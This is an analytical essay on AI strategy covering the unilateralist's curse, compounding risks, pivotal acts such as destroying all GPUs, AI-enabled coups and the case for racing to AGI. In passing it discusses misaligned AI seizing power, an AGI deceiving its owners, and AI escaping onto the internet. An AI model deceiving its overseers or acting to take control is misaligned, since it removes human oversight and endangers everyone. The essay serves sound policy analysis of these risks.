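A majority vote does well because it follows the middle opinion rather than the most optimistic one. But the result depends on who can vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes people who gave up that ability because they thought the act was dangerous. A vote among companies building AGI would leave out the researchers who refused to build it, as well as the billions of people who would have to live with the result.

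The curse works in reverse when any actor can block a plan, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. Five well-meaning actors with vetoes would stop a beneficial plan 58 percent of the time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, although national interests explain some of their votes. An agreement to pause AI development would face the same difficulty if it needed the consent of every major power. A power that refused to join because of its own doubts would be acting as unilaterally as one that launched a desperate plan.

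Someone planning a desperate act may well be right that the AI companies are the real unilateralists, since they are putting everyone at risk without permission. But that doesn't make the planner's own judgement any more reliable.

A more general objection is that people who defy their contemporaries have often done great good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. It adds that society already discourages dissent in many ways, from prison to lost promotions, so another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest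 that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures.

Most of these examples are of little use in judging desperate gambles on AI. Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, could see whom they were saving. They also faced opponents with different values, whereas the curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Semmelweis had hospital death rates as evidence that doctors should wash their hands. Petrov, a Soviet officer, used his own judgement to avoid a drastic response rather than to start one when he decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

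Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. For instance, a researcher who finds a promising drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely but extreme disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs in all three. A plan to save the world from superintelligence would have no later stage of testing to catch its flaws.

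### When separate gambles add up

Several actors can together cause a catastrophe even if each judges its own gamble correctly. If ten developers each release a system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a single failure is fatal for everyone, the chance of survival is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, assuming the risks are independent.

Suppose humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving if none of them went ahead, and would be out of danger if all ten succeeded. A developer who thinks only about its own system compares 80 percent with 50 and takes the gamble. If all ten do the same, they cut the chance of survival from 50 percent to 11. For N such gambles to be as good as a default with a survival chance of s, each needs a success rate of

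s^(1/N)

If the baseline risk is 50 percent, ten gambles would each need a 93 percent chance of success to match the default. If the baseline risk is 95 percent, a single gamble needs a 5 percent chance, but ten gambles would each need 74 percent.

This problem would exist even if everyone had perfect judgement, so developers can't solve it by discounting their own estimates. They have to take fewer gambles or make each one safer.

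Risks multiply in the same way within a single project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developing AGI brings several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse, and that solving alignment would remove only one of them. Suppose each of the ten systems is 80 percent safe because it carries three independent risks of about 7 percent each, including misalignment. Solving alignment completely would make each system 86 percent safe, but the chance that all ten turn out well would be only 23 percent.

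The total also depends on how one developer's success affects everyone else. If the first finished system either kills everyone or safely prevents anyone else from causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival stays at 80 percent regardless of the number of developers. If one success could make up for any number of failures, more attempts would help. Ten plans, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success 65 percent of the time.

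Participants in an online debate about merging AGI projects disagreed about which of these cases is realistic. One argued that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so building an aligned system three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one would not help much. Another replied that a single responsible developer could transform the situation, either by sharing an alignment method that others could use or by producing convincing evidence that standard training methods are dangerous. They expected this to hold for the next few years, but thought it could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

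The 11 percent figure is right only if the systems fail independently. If all ten developers rely on the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of survival is 80 percent. Real developers share many techniques but differ in how careful they are, so the real chance probably lies between these two figures. Someone considering a desperate gamble therefore needs to know how many others are likely to take one, and a widespread belief that the world is doomed would increase that number.

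## Pivotal acts

When several developers each release a risky system, the dangers add up unless the first safe system can stop the others from doing harm. Some people who expect disaster by default have therefore looked for a "pivotal act", a single action a safe system could take to end the danger from all the rest.

### A narrow definition

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. "Pivotal" once covered disasters too, so an AI that killed everyone would have counted as a pivotal event. That left researchers without a precise word for actions that would secure a good outcome. By late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds.

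Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces among many other cards. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1 percent is not. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is not pivotal either, though he calls it highly desirable, and with 8 billion people alive it would save 80 million lives on average. A joker that kept any ace from ever turning up would also decide the future, but not necessarily for the better.

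Yudkowsky deliberately made the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. A grant applicant could claim that a paper on unemployed truck drivers matters to human survival because unemployment could slow growth, which could make countries hostile and lead them to start an AI arms race. Yudkowsky also excludes an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. Its proofs might help alignment research a little, along with many other things, but the race to build dangerous AI would continue as before.

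If an AI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, that would qualify as a pivotal act. In one week the copies would have nearly two centuries to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would have far more time than everyone else.

The other stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act has to be, and says he doesn't advocate it. He says the act he has in mind would be easier to do safely but just as politically unacceptable.

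In everyday use, "pivotal act" has come to mean shutting down every other AGI project. Some people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years, but a delay fits the definition only if someone also has a plan for using those years to make the world safe.

### Why the first safe project might have to stop the others

In a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described what he considered a best case. For three months to two years, only a few actors have AGI, and they choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After that, so many others have AGI that not all of them will be as careful. The argument for a pivotal act builds on this scenario.

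1. One safe project does not stop the next project from being unsafe.
2. Persuasion and regulation will not stop it in time either.
3. So the first project that can stop the others must do so.

A weak AI system can be safe without protecting anyone from other systems. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is very safe, but building one does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. One participant in an online discussion suggested that a strong and safe system could make people harder to kill, for example by developing vaccines quickly, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. This would work only if defence could keep up with attack. The same participant conceded that caution takes time, so less careful projects might overtake the leader.

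Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that even if every powerful actor refrained from building AGI, that would only delay it. Chips and knowledge would keep spreading until weaker actors could build it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

The case for a pivotal act depends on the baseline risk. Suppose a team already has an aligned AGI and thinks a pivotal act has a 40 percent chance of working, with catastrophe if it fails. By the break-even rule, the team should act if it thinks the world has less than a 40 percent chance of surviving otherwise. If it expects governments to handle the risk reasonably well and puts that chance at 80 percent, it should not interfere with other projects.

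Yudkowsky's standard shows how large a gamble a high enough baseline risk can justify. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He added that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk to under 5 percent with slightly more effort. Even a risk near 50 percent is an improvement on near-certain extinction, but accepting it would seem monstrous to someone who puts the baseline risk at 10 percent.

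One defender of pivotal acts objects to calling them gambles, saying they are less like a Hail Mary pass than like a particular key for a particular lock. But if a pivotal act is the only way to survive, the chance of survival without it is zero, and the break-even rule already permits any gamble that has some chance of success. Calling the act necessary amounts to saying that the baseline risk is close to 100 percent, and it needs just as much evidence.

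### An AI for a single task

Proponents of pivotal acts hope that developers could align an AI for one job long before they could align one to run the world. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a "Task AGI", which follows human orders of limited scope, with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A Task AGI asked for a pink car should paint one car pink and stop.

Such a system could check with its users before and during the job, and its developers could make it only as powerful as the job requires. They would also have less to explain to it, because describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is probably easier than describing everything people value. Even so, the article suggests only that these advantages might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

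MIRI (2017) put this idea at the centre of its strategy. In an appeal to donors, it worked backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, and before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", when AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to develop some protective technology. The project that built it would need a technical lead, strict secrecy, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

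Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, doubted that the distinction would add much safety. He thought an AI that needed a human decision at every important point would be at a huge disadvantage against one that did not. He also doubted that an AI could carry out instructions carefully unless it could predict what its user would consider harmful, and an AI that could predict this would rarely need to ask. Yudkowsky replied that it should be much easier to teach an AI to avoid needless side effects, and to report the large ones it expects, than to teach it all of human values.

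But an AI built for a limited job may still have broad abilities. Yudkowsky compares this to the impossibility of building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He also thinks that no act weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could stop every other AGI project. The AI would have to be capable of terrible harm and reliably not do it, so its developers would need to have solved much of the alignment problem already.

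Pessimism about alignment makes a pivotal act seem more urgent, but it also makes the act less likely to work, which weakens the link between a high baseline risk and the case for acting. Suppose a pivotal act works 80 percent of the time if the AI is aligned and ends in catastrophe if it isn't. Someone who gives the developers an even chance of having aligned their AI would put the act's chance of success at 40 percent. Someone who gives them a 5 percent chance would put it at 4 percent. The second person probably also expects a worse outcome without the act, for the same reason.

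### Critch's objections

Ngo suggested gentler candidates. One was to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without fearing that the other was secretly racing. Another was to scare key decision-makers into slowing progress by producing evidence of the danger. He predicted that Yudkowsky would consider neither pivotal enough.

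In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) responds to the argument that a safe AGI project should shut down the others, which he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe project will not protect people if the world lets unsafe ones continue. But he denies that the safe project must therefore attack the others. His main reply is that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities on its way to AGI, and can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

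At least one such demonstration has since occurred. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions a Fox News segment in which Malo Bourgon of MIRI connected Mythos to broader concerns about advanced AI. As Critch expected, a dangerous ability appeared before superintelligence and news of it reached a mass audience, but it is not yet clear whether effective regulation will follow in time.

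Critch also objects that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. The project has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with such a team. As the team grows, its members begin to distrust newcomers who disagree with the plan. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

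Rivals will also hear about the plan, for instance from former employees. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. Critch adds in a later post that the head of such a company would have reason to fear the staff. People willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer, such as by leaving with the AI on a thumb drive.

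These harms can make the plan a mistake even if the act itself would be worthwhile. Consider a team with a 10 percent chance of building the first aligned AGI, in a world with a 15 percent chance of survival by default, which matches Critch's p(doom) of 85 percent. If a pivotal act would raise the chance of survival to 40 percent, having the plan adds 2.5 percentage points, because the team can use it only one time in ten. But if the plan makes rivals reckless enough to lower the chance of survival from 15 to 12 percent in the other nine cases, it subtracts 2.7 points.

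Critch's last objection is to AGI companies developing ways to disable other people's computer hardware. He thinks humanity should develop such methods for emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, and would prefer ones that don't involve explosives. But an AGI that helps its owners invade other people's property might be deceiving those owners, and a company acting on its own judgement would be subject to the unilateralist's curse.

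Some readers replied that the people Critch criticises disagree with him because they are much more pessimistic about whether anyone can gather convincing evidence and get global institutions to act on it, not because they reason badly. If the United Nations can't be persuaded to care, it doesn't help to say that stopping dangerous AI is its job. As one reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suspected that most supporters of a pivotal act would agree that it is unlikely to succeed, but think regulation is even less likely to.

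This is a good answer to the charge of faulty logic. If outsiders will not act in time, the conclusion follows much more easily. But the case for force then depends on a forecast about politics, and evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous does little to support that forecast. In the discussions, Yudkowsky took Covid-19 to show a general failure of government. Others took it to show how wary the public can be of new technology, or pointed out that governments ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, with Taiwan among the better ones.

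One critic complained that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they are worse than the difficulty of getting every major government to cooperate. Critch's estimate of the harm done by hostile intentions is also as untested as his opponents' estimate of how effective governments would be. Still, pessimism about governments doesn't answer his point that rivals would react to the plan whether or not governments were effective.

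### Whether one act would be enough

Other critics think that searching for a single decisive act is a poor approach to safety. One gives the example of a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by working on many parts of the system and adding layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another. Nobody would design a safety programme around dramatic interventions, even though an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor properly. The same critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

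A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI has no precedent, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence about AGI. In this view, the world is headed for destruction by default, and a smooth series of improvements will not save it. The defender also argued that people like the vaguer alternatives because they have not had to work out the unpleasant details.

Small improvements can, in principle, add up to a large one. In the card game, changing the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81. Twenty separate steps that each improved the odds by a quarter would have about the same effect. The first would raise the share only from 10 to about 12 percent, so it would not be pivotal under Yudkowsky's definition, and neither would any of the others. The definition helps people avoid fooling themselves about trivial work, but it can lead them to overlook work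 that matters in combination.

Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly AGI will arrive. The defender of pivotal acts expected it to be a new invention rather than a larger version of the language models of 2022. If so, there may be little time for small steps between the first warning and the first fatal system. The critic expected more continuity, and thought developers might have commercial reasons to make their systems better aligned as those systems became more powerful. Since then, AI has improved through a long series of models rather than in one leap. This favours the critic so far, but doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

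A successful act might also gain less time than its supporters hope. If it destroyed the world's chips, people would still know how to make more, and someone would have to keep stopping them. Time pressure could also come from inside the winning project. In one thought experiment, an AI permanently shuts down every competitor with the approval of the UN Security Council, but the people in charge must still choose the goals of a more powerful successor in a hurry. One proposed goal has a hidden flaw that would cause humanity to die out peacefully over a few dozen generations, and they might choose it if nobody finds the flaw in time.

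An estimate of an act's success should therefore include the chance that people use the time well. If an act has a 40 percent chance of stopping the other projects, and a 30 percent chance of providing enough time when it does, it offers a 12 percent chance of lasting safety, which is worse than a default with a 15 percent chance.

### Pivotal processes

Critch does not think humanity can stay on its present course. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes the change that would make the world safe from the way it comes about. The change could come through a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes it, or through a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each bring about part of it.

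Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Some organisations would design the devices, others would build them, and governments would install them in their own territories. Critch doesn't predict that this will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer than a single act because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would have to run a company whose staff alarm everyone else.

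Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to acknowledge frankly that such things are scary.

Other readers raised practical problems. A system that could recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a capable AI could probably hack it. A false alarm would destroy innocent people's equipment. If the network's operators were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia, firing the device could be an act of war.

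Spreading the work among many institutions changes who has to agree to the coercion, though Yudkowsky is right that it does not remove it. A government that disables a computer on its own territory, under a law that courts can review, faces more checks than a company that does so worldwide on its own authority, and it gives rivals less reason to panic.

Involving more people can make a plan either weaker or stronger. If ten institutions must all do their part, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the plan works about 35 percent of the time. But if three independent safeguards each catch 70 percent of dangerous projects, only 2.7 percent get past all three. Defenders of pivotal acts tend to see international cooperation as the first kind of plan, where each added participant is another way to fail. The layers of protection in a nuclear plant are the second kind. A global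 halt to AI development is partly both, since one major power can undo it by refusing, but several kinds of monitoring can make cheating harder.

Another reader described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone every government obeyed would need no superintelligence. Since neither is plausible, any realistic plan needs some of each ability. Critch liked this description and said the debate had wrongly treated the choice as either-or.

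The two camps remained far apart. In the exchange about continuity, the defender of pivotal acts estimated a 2 to 5 percent chance that, if anything saved the future, it would be a pivotal process, while the critic gave pivotal acts about the same chance.

### The act as a seizure of power

A team that could destroy every AI chip on Earth, and stop anyone from replacing them, could also coerce governments. Even if its members wanted only to prevent extinction, the rest of the world would have to rely on their good intentions and those of their successors.

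Arbital's article acknowledges that a Task AGI has the disadvantage of tempting its users for as long as they have it. A Sovereign acts on its own once it is built, so its makers face temptation mainly while they are building it. Even a carefully worded order to a Task AGI, such as to give the user the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, leaves the user to decide which projects are unsafe.

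In 2025 researchers began to study AI-enabled coups as a separate subject. People who seize power have usually needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A small group that used AI systems to do this work would not need their consent. The danger is greatest if a few leaders control the most capable systems and nobody else has anything comparable.

MIRI's 2017 list of requirements for a project preparing a pivotal act included both trustworthy leaders and secret research, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the leaders are trustworthy. To a rival company or government, a sincere rescue and a planned coup would look much the same until it was too late to resist.

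Suppose again that the default offers a 15 percent chance of survival and the act has a 40 percent chance of working. Let h be the chance that a successful team gives up its power, and let w be the value of a future that it rules permanently, where a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0. The act is then better than the default only if

0.4(h + (1 − h)w) > 0.15

If permanent rule by the team would be worth a tenth of a good future, h must be more than about 31 percent. If it would be as bad as a good future is good (w = −1), h must be more than about 69 percent. Few people would trust an unknown, unaccountable group that much, and the group's own members are badly placed to judge its trustworthiness.

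A takeover by people might not even keep AI under control. One participant in a discussion of AI-enabled coups argued that plotters would make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust their AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to monitor it.

Some supporters of pivotal acts share these worries about the existing companies. One distinguished between saying that humanity needs a pivotal act and recommending that the leading AI developers attempt one. Such an act would take very good judgement, and this supporter thinks people who are speeding up the technology have already shown that theirs is bad. That position is consistent, but it means that some supporters would not trust the groups closest to being able to carry out a pivotal act.

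### Where MIRI and the laboratories now stand

MIRI has moved away from the plan it described in 2017. According to MIRI (2025), until about 2022 it focused mainly on technical research meant to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. Since then it has concentrated on warning the public and policymakers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. By summer 2026, MIRI's staff were giving interviews about the danger and had published six new papers on technical governance.

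MIRI changed course because it lost confidence that anyone will have an aligned AGI in time to carry out the kind of pivotal act it once had in mind. MIRI (2026) still considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. It is now trying to persuade governments, which the argument for pivotal acts assumed would act too late. Its political proposals are still more drastic than Critch's example of an immune system, but an agreement among many states is much closer to his pivotal process than to a single act by one laboratory.

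In 2022, Critch wrote that he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support pivotal acts. None of them has since announced plans for one. That is only weak evidence about what their leaders would do with a decisive lead, because a company that intended to shut down its rivals would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Policy researchers also discuss a government version of the idea, in which the United States sets up a national project, races to build advanced AI first, and uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. The government would have more legal authority than a company, at least at home. But other countries would have the same reasons for fear that Critch describes, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

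## The case for racing to build it first

Many people who build advanced AI say they want to finish ahead of their rivals, though few say they want to disable their rivals' computers. The race-to-win argument requires less of the winner than a pivotal act does, since a lead and some influence might be enough. The argument has three stated premises.

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI whatever this actor does.
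2. The odds of a good outcome depend on how careful the builder is and what the builder values.
3. The leader gets time to work on safety, or influence over the rules, that a follower does not get.

A careful actor should therefore try to be first. For someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, this is a high-variance gamble, because they would be helping to build a technology they expect to be fatal in the hope that a more careful actor wins. The argument also works only if one more competitor does not make the race itself more dangerous, an assumption its supporters seldom state.

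Winning the race means different things for a company and a state. A company competes mostly with other companies, several of them subject to the same laws, and its lead is usually a matter of months. If it wins, it gets customers, talented staff and lawmakers' attention. A state's rivals answer to no common authority, and the state that wins might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

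People often conflate the two versions, but neither implies the other. If the United States must stay ahead of China, it might do so as easily with three leading AI companies as with four, so fear of China is not by itself a reason to found a fourth.

### What the founders said

OpenAI began with the version of this argument that applies to companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

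In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued about who should control the company. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but they also objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Their distrust of Musk rested on the second premise, as did his distrust of Hassabis.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He launched xAI the same year, arguing that the race would go on without him.

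Amodei (2026) gives one of the fullest defences of the company version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that a careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy and attract staff who care about safety, so that rivals have to match its standards to compete for them. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

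Amodei (2026) also makes this argument about states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He has also argued that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in democratic countries stopped, and says he sees no way to persuade them otherwise.

The best-known case for a national race comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought the survival of the free world would be at stake. He also argued that the danger of misalignment was a reason to race. With a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on alignment, and could negotiate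 an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

### What the companies promise if rivals do not stop

The companies' safety policies have moved towards the race-to-win argument. Anthropic published its first policy in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

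In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

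The new policy promises delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument. It will then delay as needed to match them.

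Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation the race-to-win argument describes. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty about this but thought it had replaced hard limits with its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks.

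OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition is the right one, but OpenAI would be judging whether it was met while losing customers to the careless rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

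Companies can be more cautious than their policies require. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is". Yet Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. Its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Six weeks is short, and a company with some of the best models can delay more easily than one that is behind, but the episode suggests that caution may do a company less harm than proponents of racing assume.

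### More than one way to lose

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a state's own interests. They argue this even though, for most of their case, they accept that AGI is feasible soon, that the first state to control it could dominate the others, and that it matters a great deal which state that is.

Their first objection is that the risks alignment doesn't remove would also threaten the winner. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse by whoever controls the technology, a preventive war started by a rival that fears being dominated, social collapse under a series of rapid shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each behave as intended. These disasters could also happen long after the first AGI, for instance if a later, more powerful system turned out to be misaligned.

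Other risks make it less valuable for a careful state to win the race. Suppose a careful state has a 70 percent chance of aligning its AI and a careless one has a 50 percent chance, a difference of 20 points. If there are four other risks, and each independently leaves a 90 percent chance of survival whoever wins, the overall chances of survival fall to 46 and 33 percent, a difference of 13 points.

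A defender of racing can reply that aligned AI would help with the other four risks, and that a careful state would probably handle all of them better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AI could help somewhat. But much of the remedy is passing laws, negotiating with rivals and adapting institutions, and a race uses up the time needed to do these things.

Defenders also point out that researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to align them. This is a good reason to build such systems eventually, but not to hurry from each one to the next. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing systems for danger, and these tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails.

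The second objection is that the first state to build AGI may not get a decisive advantage. Dominance might require AI that is many steps ahead of everyone else's, and the leader may be only one or two ahead. Rivals can copy a leading model's outputs or steal the model itself, and current security at AI companies would not stop a determined state. A country that expects to be dominated might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

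The usual reply is that AI could begin to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. That would greatly increase the rewards of being first, but it would also leave people the least time to notice and correct a problem, which raises the chance that no state ends up in control.

The third objection is that racing makes rivals race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. If a rival has not yet decided to race, a country that starts racing can cause the race it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they argue that no state faces such a rival.

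In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an American race to superintelligence would risk losing to China, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They see no clear public sign that China is trying to get there first. They add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China.

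Critics are especially doubtful about Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead over China for safety work. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that the Chinese government would then accept American terms or could be overthrown without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that the American government would slow down once ahead, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

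Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is less likely while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But advocates of a national race need to convince their own government that the winner will dominate the world, and if they succeed, the rival government will probably come to believe it too.

Supporters of a race could answer that public statements are poor evidence of a rival's intentions, and that by the time China's intentions were clear it might be too late to catch up. The United States' lead in chips gives it some protection against falling behind. The Decoder reports that a policy paper by Anthropic cites an estimate putting the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make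 them the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If that is right, the United States can protect its lead by controlling chips rather than by building dangerous systems sooner. This protection is incomplete, since Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, partly with smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

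The United States has at least twice raced against a rival that was much further behind than it feared. German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilard and other refugees also knew how capable the physicists who had stayed in Germany were, above all Werner Heisenberg, so their fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

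But Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 its leaders concluded that one would take too long to affect the war, and they modestly funded reactor research instead. By the end of the war its physicists had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, yet they had believed they were ahead of the Allies. In August 1945 Britain was holding ten of them in an English country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news from Hiroshima.

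The Americans could not have known this when they committed to building the bomb in 1942, but by 1944 they could. British intelligence already doubted that Germany had a serious programme, and in November an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg which convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, and almost all of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed when he left. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, and the war against Japan had given it a new purpose.

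The race against Germany also encouraged the Soviet Union to enter. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret. Spies inside the Manhattan Project later supplied the design that Soviet scientists copied for their first bomb, which ended the American monopoly after four years. The Soviet Union would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, but the American project showed that one was possible and made it easier to build.

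The second mistake followed the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the United States already had dozens.

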